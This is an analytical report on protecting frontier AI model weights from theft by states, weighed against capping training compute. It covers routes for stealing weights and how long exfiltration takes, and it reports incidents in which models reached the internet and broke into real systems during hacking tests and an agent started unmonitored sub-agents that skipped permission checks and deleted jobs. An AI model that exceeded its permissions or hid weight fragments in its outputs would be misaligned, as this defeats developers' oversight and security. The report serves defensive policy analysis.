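Greenblatt wanted a more definite plan, one that would delay the step from AI that can replace human workers to AI far beyond human ability, perhaps by at least five years, and use huge amounts of AI labour to achieve this delay. He feared that without such a plan, developers might by default build the stronger systems as quickly as they could. In that case the seventh premise would be false, and good security would leave the leading developer with an unsafe model that nobody else had yet. A cap has a clear advantage here because it restrains the leader's training whether or not the leader intends to be careful.

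### Reasons for preferring security to a cap

Even if all seven premises are true, a government could both require weight security and cap compute. Someone who prefers security alone needs a reason to think that a cap would do harm or can't happen.

The companies' usual reason is that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky adds that a lone pause might fail even as a warning. He expects evidence about danger to stay inconclusive for a long time, as it did in Anthropic's biology tests, so a pause would look like a false alarm. GovAI notes that a mandatory pause also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed the threshold that triggers it. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure under the old policy, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

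These are good objections to a company stopping by itself, but they don't favour security over a cap. Security also loses much of its social value unless the whole field takes part, as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged. If acting alone is futile, that is an argument for common rules, which could cover security, compute or both.

Karnofsky addressed limits on everyone's training in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic there recalled a debate about three years earlier in which some people wanted to persuade governments to limit training compute, because it was one of the most obvious correlates of risk. The critic said most of the effort had instead gone into testing models and making conditional promises. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs, only for reporting requirements above a compute threshold.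 His reply is a judgement about politics and leaves open whether a cap would be a good idea. Another commenter objected that political will depends partly on AI companies, which could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

Amodei's argument about autocracies does apply to caps. He expects authoritarian countries to keep developing AI even if every company in democratic countries slowed down by agreement or by law, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce a wider limit. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* concludes more mildly that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without a pause on new computing hardware, would have ambiguous effects on global risk. A global, effectively enforced pause that also stopped some hardware production could reduce the risk significantly.

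The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could enforce a global limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. During a later pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. In Gan's model, such an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This result rests on assumed costs and benefits, and it doesn't show that either government would let the inspectors in. Amodei doesn't object to limits on compute in principle. He favours export controls, which limit other countries' compute, and thinks they may be the most important single measure available.

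Another reason is that compute is a rough proxy for danger. Anthropic makes this point about thresholds, and applying it to caps is part of the reconstruction. The proxy also gets worse with time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021 because chips got cheaper and methods got better. Better methods alone would allow developers to train a more capable model every year under a cap fixed in FLOP.

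A regulator can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but a developer can test a model's abilities only once training has produced something to test. A rule that requires stronger security for more dangerous models depends on those tests. Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but that counts against a cap only if the tests are a better guide.

### How much time weight security can buy

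According to Pilz and colleagues, falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead. The access effect limits how long a well-guarded model remains exclusive, and a simple formula can roughly estimate that period.

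Suppose a follower has 1/R of the compute that the leader used for its present best model. The follower's compute grows by a factor c each year. Methods improve by a factor e each year, meaning that the same result takes 1/e of the compute. After T years, the follower can carry out the equivalent of (c × e)^T / R of the leader's training run. It matches the leader's present model when that fraction reaches 1, which gives

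T = ln R / ln(c × e).

This example uses illustrative values of R = 10 and e = 3. If the follower's compute doesn't grow, c = 1 and T = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If its compute triples every year, c = 3 and T = ln 10 / ln 9, or about 1.05 years, because a ninefold gain in one year is just short of the tenfold gain the follower needs.

The table keeps e = 3 and varies the leader's advantage.

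| Leader's advantage in compute (R) | Years to match if the follower's compute stays level (c = 1) | Years to match if it triples every year (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

A leader with 100 times the follower's compute has only twice the lead time of a leader with 10 times. If the follower's compute triples every year, the hundredfold advantage lasts no longer than a tenfold advantage over a follower whose compute stays level. Chip controls, which affect how fast the follower's compute grows, could therefore matter as much to the argument as the leader's own spending.

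Theft brings T down to nearly zero, or to however long it takes to copy the file and find chips to run it on. Stopping theft therefore adds at most the delay that the other routes leave. With R = 10 and c = e = 3, perfect security adds at most 1.05 years. That maximum falls to four months if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model after four months.

The expected gain is smaller still, since a theft might never have happened and security might fail. If better security reduces the chance of an early theft from 60% to 20%, the expected gain is at most 0.4 × 1.05 years, or about five months.

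This limit applies to one model. If the leader's compute and methods improve as fast as the follower's, the follower stays T years behind, and each new model stays exclusive for the same period. A steady lead may be what matters in a military contest. For help with biological weapons, what matters is when the ability becomes common, and a steady lead doesn't delay that. The leader could use the interval to build defences with its stronger models, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

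The formula includes only compute and methods, but Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs also take talented engineers and enough data. Its growth rates are constant, although a model that automates AI research could raise e for anyone who has it, including a thief. It also gives the follower the leader's methods from the start. If the leader has secret methods that make its compute go m times as far, the follower has to close a gap of R × m instead of R. With m = 3 and e = 3, those secrets add a year to T when c = 1 and half a year when c = 3, and a leak would eliminate that extra time at once.

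The largest omission may be that followers learn from leaders. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the frontier. The absorbed knowledge closes about a tenth of the gap each month. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, this help fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. A follower that starts equally far behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months because it relies more on its own research.

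Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% follows from them, so none of these figures is a measurement. But if real followers depend on the leader anywhere near that much, the leader partly controls e, and keeping methods secret would slow even a follower that never steals weights.

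## Whether model weights can be protected against states

Some leading models have leaked without help from spies. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its examples were Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, and somebody put a copy online. A developer can avoid such leaks by not sharing the weights. A state's intelligence service is much harder to stop, because it can spend years on one target, break into the target's suppliers and recruit its staff.

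### Ways of reaching the weights

RAND drew up a list of attack methods and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It interviewed 32 people, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. Most methods on the list were based on a real attack on some digital system. RAND also included methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said had worked in practice, though there was no public evidence that they had.

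The feasibility scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some disagreed strongly. The scores behind the security levels are therefore informed guesses about attackers, and nobody has publicly tested how a thousand state specialists would fare against an AI company.

The table sorts the main methods into six families, more coarsely than RAND does.

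| Route | What the attacker does | Common defences |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Runs code on a machine that can read the weights, perhaps through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about | Allowing only approved programs; dividing the network into separate parts |
| Credentials | Steals a password, a key or an open login session | Hardware security keys; frequent re-authentication |
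| Insiders | Bribes, threatens or persuades an employee, or gets an agent hired | Vetting; a second person's approval; monitoring |
| Suppliers | Tampers with servers or software before delivery, or breaks into the company that hosts them | Checks on suppliers and on what they deliver |
| Physical access | Enters a data centre to remove a drive or attach a device | Guards, locks, tamper alarms, encrypted drives |
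| The model's own outputs | Hides pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary replies | Limits on outgoing data; checks on the replies |

A serious attack would probably combine several of these. Suppose a state wants the weights of Corvane, the hypothetical developer. Its hackers break into a small software supplier and add a few lines to an update. The update lets them take over an administrator's login session at Corvane, which gives them access to the weights. They still have to move a terabyte of data out of Corvane's network. Each step gives Corvane a chance to notice them, which is why security teams prefer several moderate barriers to a single strong one.

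### Fewer places to read the file

Every server that handles customers' requests must hold the weights in memory, so a popular model exists in many copies, often in data centres owned by other companies. RAND assumes that a commercial model must be online almost all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

A developer can still reduce the number of places where anyone can read the weights as a file. Most staff can use a model through an interface that hides the weights, but a few jobs, such as moving a model to a new cluster, need the whole file. The developer can require two people to approve those jobs, so that a spy who has recruited one employee must also recruit or deceive another.

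Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage. The processor keeps the decrypted weights in an area that the server's operating system and administrators can't read. Before receiving the weights, the processor sends a signed description of the software it is running, and a separate system releases the decryption key only if the description matches an approved version. An attacker who has taken over a rented server would then find only encrypted data in its memory. The developer still has to trust the chip maker and the approved software, and a state with access to the hardware may be able to bypass these protections.

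Vetting is harder for AI companies than for governments. A government can ask applicants for secret work about their debts and foreign relatives, and can refuse anyone it has doubts about. An AI company recruits worldwide from a small pool of researchers, and many people who work on its models aren't its employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors. Anthropic left their vetting to the vendors, and later admitted that a hostile actor could probably have been hired by one of them before April 2026. The jobs gave access to the models' answers, not the weights, but intelligence services look for loosely supervised jobs like these.

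Anthropic has told the public more than most developers about how it guards weights. The report it published with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 lists two-person authorisation, control over the software on employees' machines, rules for managing changes to its systems, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later and longer document, found ten controls there. These include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, restrictions on where in the cloud the weights may be stored, and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but it redacted the caveats and did not say which six controls they apply to. The redactions are sensible because attackers can read the report too, but they prevent outsiders from judging how complete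 the controls are.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the file. A trillion weights at one byte each fill 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 1 gigabit a second carries 10⁹ bits each second, so the theft takes

(8 × 10¹²) / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. A thief could start after dinner and finish before the morning shift. At 1 megabit a second the same file takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days.

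The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections. If Corvane's cluster has 100 connections, each limited to 1 megabit a second, a thief who can use all of them needs only about 22 hours to copy the weights out. Compressing the weights to four bits each, the format Moonshot AI chose for Kimi K3, also helps the thief because it halves the file size, cutting the time over a single 1-megabit connection to 46 days.

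A strict limit is easiest to apply to a cluster that only trains models, because a cluster that serves customers has to send out answers. Text answers take up little bandwidth, though. Suppose Corvane's models send customers 100 billion tokens a day. At about four bytes per token, that is 400 gigabytes a day, or an average of 37 megabits a second. Images, files and ordinary software traffic would add a lot to that. A thief who replaced all of the text with pieces of the trillion-byte file would finish in two and a half days, but customers would notice at once. Replacing only 1% of the text would stretch the theft to about 250 days.

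A limit therefore slows a theft without stopping it. RAND assumes an SL4-class operation can take a year and an SL5-class operation several years, so a state could easily wait 93 days. The stolen model would also keep most of its value. In the earlier example of a follower who needs 1.05 years to match the leader independently, a theft that takes 93 days still saves more than nine months. The limit is useful only if monitoring detects the traffic before the transfer finishes.

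Anthropic's recent record of noticing faults in its safeguards is mixed. The vendor platforms ran without their filters against biological misuse for eleven months. The fault went undetected because the flag that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have caught. It didn't involve the security of weights, but a leak of 1 megabit a second lasting as long would have sent out the trillion-byte file three times. Anthropic concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other, similar faults that it didn't know about.

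### Cutting the cluster off

An air-gapped cluster isn't connected to outside networks, so a thief has to go in person or get someone or something inside to carry the weights out. The isolation also restricts researchers, who can't install software packages from the internet, look something up on the same machine or work from home. Every update coming in and every result going out has to take a route that guards can inspect.

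In April 2026 Anthropic began to study what protecting its model weights against states would involve. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with dates, includes two security projects described as "moonshots". For one, staff built a prototype of the company's main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. They ran real workloads in it to measure lost productivity, and looked into which systems would take longest to change before Anthropic could work behind an air gap. The company considered this goal broadly achieved by 19 October, though it had put most of the effort into the computing environment and had not built equally strong physical protection.

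About a month later, on 5 May, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also moved the deadline from May to the end of September because it wanted the same people to work first on a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to add more safety. Karnofsky had worried in February that the company was neglecting such small, dull fixes.

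Anthropic is more hopeful in parts of its October update. It plans to run some inference systems, which generate answers, in isolated environments "in the near future", and it has started to put controls from the prototype into regular use. It hasn't withdrawn its doubts about isolating all of its research. It has also added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more as it builds its own.

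Isolation fails easily in practice, as Anthropic discovered in another part of its business. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another company. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access and objects that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Test environments are built much less carefully than air-gapped clusters, but the people who set this one up believed it was closed, and nobody checked well enough.

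Anthropic's other moonshot, inference verification, checks that each of the model's replies came from a particular set of weights. An attacker who controlled a server could make it send out fragments of the weights disguised as replies to customers. If the same weights and the same request would not have produced a reply, something on the server has interfered. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service. It has also started signing all its internal token traffic, so that nobody can alter the text unnoticed between machines. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault.

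Anthropic describes the aim of verification as confidence that nobody has tampered with the stream of tokens. Its update doesn't mention theft, so the use against theft is an inference, though a strong one. A verified reply leaves a thief very little room to hide data, so the thief could use much less of the 37 megabits a second in the example above. Verification wouldn't stop a spy from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

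### How well the leading developers are protected

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, said it could not verify the claim. SL3 isn't meant to stop a capable state, and a company just below it might not reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee either.

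Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair point about precision. An outside assessor can't see most of the controls and might rate them too low, or might rate them too high by missing the ones that have failed unnoticed. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, agreed that neither was fully at SL3.

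The rating is also close to what one would expect from Anthropic's own documents. ai.rud.is reports that the August risk report excluded sophisticated insiders and states that chain together zero-day flaws in new ways from the scope of ASL-3 protection. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't meet the higher standard of protecting against them, and believed no other frontier developer did. So the dispute over RAND's access is about whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it, and nobody involved claims it has reached SL4.

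In May 2025, shortly before it put its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic changed its standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only some of them. At the time, the company was more worried about jailbreaks and sabotage by its own AI.

Those reasons suggest that insider theft mattered less for the models of 2025, not that it would be difficult. Anthropic's policy also uses "sophisticated" in an unusual way, to cover any insider who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An engineer of no special cunning would qualify, and a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit such a person. RAND's SL3 does cover disloyal employees, which may be one reason a company that meets its own ASL-3 standard could fall a little short of SL3.

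Anthropic's weights are harder to protect because some employees of cloud companies can reach the machines it rents. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the ASL-3 standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the company doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights. The critic thought the relevant number was how many people could reach the machines physically or over a network, whether or not they were authorised. Neither could give a figure. The critic's question is more relevant to protection against states, because a spy could use access that nobody had authorised.

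People at a supplier can gain more access than a developer intended. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several Anthropic models outside the contractors' assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The contractors could access Mythos Preview without the filters against biological misuse for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

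The defences worked as intended in that no weights left the company and the contractors never reached its core networks or customers' data. An API key gives access only to a model's answers, and the contractors stopped getting those when Anthropic cancelled the key. If they had taken the weights, the 90 minutes would have made no difference. The two weeks matter more as evidence about weights, because a thief who went unnoticed for that long could copy about 15% of a trillion-byte file at 1 megabit a second, which is too little to run, but at 10 megabits a second could copy the whole file with several days to spare.

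Some insiders are now AI agents. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring any of them. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. A thief who could direct such an agent could have used its access to the cluster without recruiting an employee.

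Anthropic plans to close that gap by keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state and aims to reach it by 1 January 2027. The records would also help against human insiders, which makes this one of the roadmap's more promising items for protection against states.

### When protection against states has to be ready

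*The Checklist* calls for protection against the strongest states' top-priority attacks (SL5) in its second chapter, when AI can replace people in every remote job. Ryan Greenblatt, in his comment on it, wanted SL5 as soon as AI greatly speeds up AI research. That could happen much earlier, because AI research is mostly programming and running experiments, which AI does well. A company could double its pace of research with models that would still do badly as accountants or estate agents.

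The disagreement turns on how much harm an early theft would do. Suppose that Corvane is ten times ahead of a rival state's best developer in effective compute, and that its AI then doubles the pace of its research. With Anthropic's illustrative figures, a year at the old pace brings a ninefold gain and a year at the doubled pace brings an 81-fold gain. If the rival carries on at the old pace, Corvane's lead after a year is

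10 × 81 / 9 = 90 times.

If the rival steals the model at the start of the year and has enough chips to use it as Corvane does, both gain 81-fold and Corvane's lead stays tenfold. The rival also gets Corvane's current model immediately, so even that tenfold lead may not be real. Corvane would lose almost everything it might have gained from getting there first, and this would happen well before AI can do every remote job.

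Bowman wanted to keep the company near the frontier, which was a reason to delay moving to SL5. A developer that moved early might fall behind, and its security would then protect a model that few people wanted to steal. This objection weakens as AI gets closer to automating research, because at that point one model can be worth stealing even if its developer never trains another.

By late 2026 this had become a near-term question. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, and according to The Next Web, the company believed its research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. One internal test measures the share of the company's past technical problems that a model can trace to their cause. An unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research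 staff would score about 85%. According to the roadmap, AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic's security dates are later than that. It aims to finish only "a strong majority" of its long list of ordinary improvements by 1 July 2027. The doubt it expressed in May 2026 about isolated networks covered a period ending between May 2027 and May 2028. By the time AI can automate research, the company expects to have completed a mock secure research environment, which is some way short of a working one. If its forecast is right, Anthropic will miss Greenblatt's deadline, and probably Bowman's later one too if full automation of research soon leads to full automation of other remote work.

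Attackers are improving in the meantime. The August risk report predicts that weight security will get harder, partly because models are becoming more capable faster than defences are maturing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found that AI had executed or directed most of the cyber operations it described, and that those behind them ranged from state services to lone individuals. RAND's levels count human specialists, but if AI lets each specialist do the work of ten, a team of ten can mount an operation that used to take a hundred. A defence built to stop criminal gangs may then face something close to a state's standard operation.

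On the same Friday in December, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to enter the networks of several US government agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and the FBI. Reuters couldn't verify this either, and China has historically denied such allegations. If the report is true, even organisations with decades of practice in keeping out foreign spies can't be sure of succeeding, and an AI company that copied their methods would still be at risk.

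AI helps defenders too. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which looks for weaknesses in important software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, and each one repaired is one fewer for an intruder to use. But defenders have to repair the flaws on all their machines, because an attacker may need only one they missed. Developers are also adding machines quickly. The August report cites new computing capacity at several providers, some with less mature security than others, as another reason protection is getting harder.

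Its remaining reason is that theft becomes more attractive as other ways of getting at a model become harder, which happens as developers check their customers more carefully and make it more difficult to train a rival on their models' answers. In 2025 Anthropic relaxed its insider standard partly because jailbreaking a model was easier than stealing it. Better protection against jailbreaks would gradually undo that reasoning.

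### What strong security costs in research speed

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that stronger protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anthropic built its prototype partly to measure the slowdown, but it hasn't published a figure.

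A rough calculation suggests how large a slowdown would be worth accepting. In the earlier example, better security cut the chance of an early theft from 60% to 20%, which was worth at most about five months of lead. If isolation makes Corvane's researchers 20% slower, the company loses 2.4 months over a year and still comes out ahead. If they work at half speed, it loses six months, more than the security could have saved. The break-even slowdown is about 42% if the security saves the full five months, and in practice it would be lower.

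This calculation assumes that rivals continue at full speed. If a law required the same isolation of every leading developer, they would all slow down and none would fall behind the others, though developers abroad would gain on them. People who already want AI to develop more slowly might count the lost speed as a benefit, because it would achieve part of what they want from a cap on training compute.

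A developer could also isolate some models and not others. RAND's assumption that a model must be online applies to models that customers use. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so air-gapping a model like that would not reduce its sales. The burden would fall entirely on its own researchers, whose work the model is supposed to speed up. An agent on an air-gapped cluster can still write code and run experiments, but it can't search the web or use outside tools. This matters less if the developer has already copied most of the software and data the agent needs onto the cluster.

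Anthropic has begun to question whether rapid AI development is desirable. In October 2026 it added a policy goal to its roadmap, on the grounds that automated research could outpace governance or safety measures. It promised that by 15 January 2027 it would either publish options for governments to target the pace of AI development directly or explain why it had decided not to.

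## What governments would have to do, and what they would ask in return

In February 2026 Anthropic was still relying on RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach and would probably require help from the national security community. A company can pay for locks, isolated networks and good engineers, but governments have other means of protection that a company can't buy or can't legally use.

### What only a state can supply

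Corvane sees only what happens on its own network. An intelligence service that has broken into a foreign hacking group may know which companies the group is targeting and which of their suppliers it has already breached. The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, runs a Super Intelligence Security Center that uses such intelligence in its work with industry. Companies learn little about these attacks otherwise. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, points out that most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in any public report. He concludes that nobody detects most state attacks. But some victims may have noticed and kept quiet.

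Stricter government vetting would also help, but it would create records worth stealing. Chinese hackers once took 22 million vetting records from the US government. A foreign intelligence service could use similar files on every researcher at the leading AI companies to work out whom to blackmail and how.

Vetting checks a person's past, while counter-intelligence looks for spies already at work. If Corvane suspects an engineer, it can read the logs on its own machines and dismiss the engineer. The FBI can get a warrant to monitor the engineer's calls, then identify the foreign intelligence officer on the other end and warn other companies that officer has approached.

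Companies usually test their defences by paying specialists to break in. These specialists have to obey the law, but a hostile state can plant a spy on the staff or tamper with another company's software that Corvane uses. Ladish thinks that governments have the best attackers, though not the best defenders, and that a company needs their help to find out whether it has reached SL5. A friendly agency would still need the software supplier's permission, but it would know how such attacks work because it carries them out abroad.

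Data centres need armed guards too, because network security doesn't stop intruders from physically stealing the drives. A state can put a cluster on a military base and pay for research that no single developer would fund. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank in Washington, proposed prizes for tamper-resistant chips and servers. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in a server's memory, was then available for a rack of servers but not yet robust enough for an entire cluster. Spies with physical access could also attack the chips directly or read the signals they give off.

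A lawsuit from a company won't deter an intelligence service, but a government can punish a thief with sanctions, expulsions or attacks of its own. It can only retaliate if someone notices the theft and works out who did it, however, and a state that expects a stolen model to decide a military contest may accept the sanctions.

Governments have failed to protect their own secrets even with all these means. Ladish says that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the designs and other intellectual property for its F-35 fighter, and that China stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors first. He also cites RAND's estimate that the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years. Even if that work had begun in earnest in 2024, it could have run until 2029, about two years after the date when Anthropic thinks AI might automate large research teams.

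### What the United States has done

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, was to take part. The plan also recommended technical standards for high-security data centres. *After Mythos*, by the think tank IAPS, was still urging the White House to speed up such standards after Anthropic announced its Mythos models.

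The US Congress passed a stronger measure in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors and add them to its purchasing rules. The requirements must cover weights, source code, training data and the methods behind a model. At their strictest, they must protect these about as well as the government protects its own national security systems.

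The requirements apply only to AI that the Pentagon acquires. If Corvane sells the Pentagon one model and keeps a stronger one for its own research, the requirements cover the first model but probably not the second. Yet The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, published an argument that the theft of unreleased internal models would do the country the most harm. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh any security benefit against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

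*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (US Congress, 2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next year's act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents.

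President Trump signed two further documents in the first week of June 2026. One of them, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closest to what RAND thought SL5 would need. In it, Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the head of national intelligence and the NSA until early October to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, attack the companies' defences in joint exercises, strengthen their data centres and do security research that the private sector can't do alone. That covers nearly everything in the list above except deterrence. But companies can decline the help, and the agencies can choose which kinds to give.

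The other document, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is an executive order mainly about what models can do. The NSA uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release. Trump added that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence to develop or publish a model.

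The agencies have since gone further in private. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted to see every model under the voluntary programme. That month, Tucker (2026) described in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* secret safety measures that the White House was working out with companies, and lawmakers' complaints that its strategy was "ad-hoc". On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA has also privately rejected or pulled back some frontier models.

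Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the encryption work. The companies were responsible for their own security, so the government couldn't count on them to keep the work safe. Partly for this reason, the administration asked for a halt to the research rather than relying on security so that it could continue. The pause covered only one subject and didn't cap compute, but it suggests that a government that doubts a developer's security may also want limits on development.

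### Duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. This applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe, whether or not they sell to any government. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign it must name the attackers they mean to stop, including at least insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. They have to include states only if they expect states to attack.

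Britain's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, could test a developer's defences. The EU has no comparable agency of its own, because its member states keep those powers, so it can more easily require developers to improve their security than help them do so.

| Measure | What the government must do | What developers must do |
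|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Nothing; the plan makes recommendations | Nothing |
| US defence act, section 1513 | The Pentagon writes security requirements | Meet them for AI that the Pentagon acquires |
| US defence act, section 6601 | The NSA writes guidance | Nothing |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Agencies set up tests of hacking ability | Nothing; they may offer early access |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Agencies form security partnerships | Nothing, unless they sell to national security agencies |
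| EU AI Act | Regulators enforce the duty | Secure the most capable models and their infrastructure |

### Control over how the model is used

Trump also set terms in NSPM-11 for companies that sell AI to national security agencies. The agencies must make sure no company can block, disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including this one, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Trump didn't make the security help conditional on these terms, but several of the same agencies are in charge of both.

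Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, explains the demand in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. The national security agencies depend on AI that they don't own and couldn't build themselves, so a supplier that changed its mind could leave them without it. But the ability to withdraw a model is valuable to a developer with a safety plan. Suppose Corvane learns that a model it has delivered to an intelligence agency sometimes deceives its users. Its own rules might require it to withdraw the model immediately, but under these terms it would have to ask first.

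An agency that wanted to rule out interference might insist on running a copy of the weights on its own machines. A classified network may be safer than Corvane's, but the copy would give spies another target.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

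The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the ruling it was challenging still stood in mid-November.

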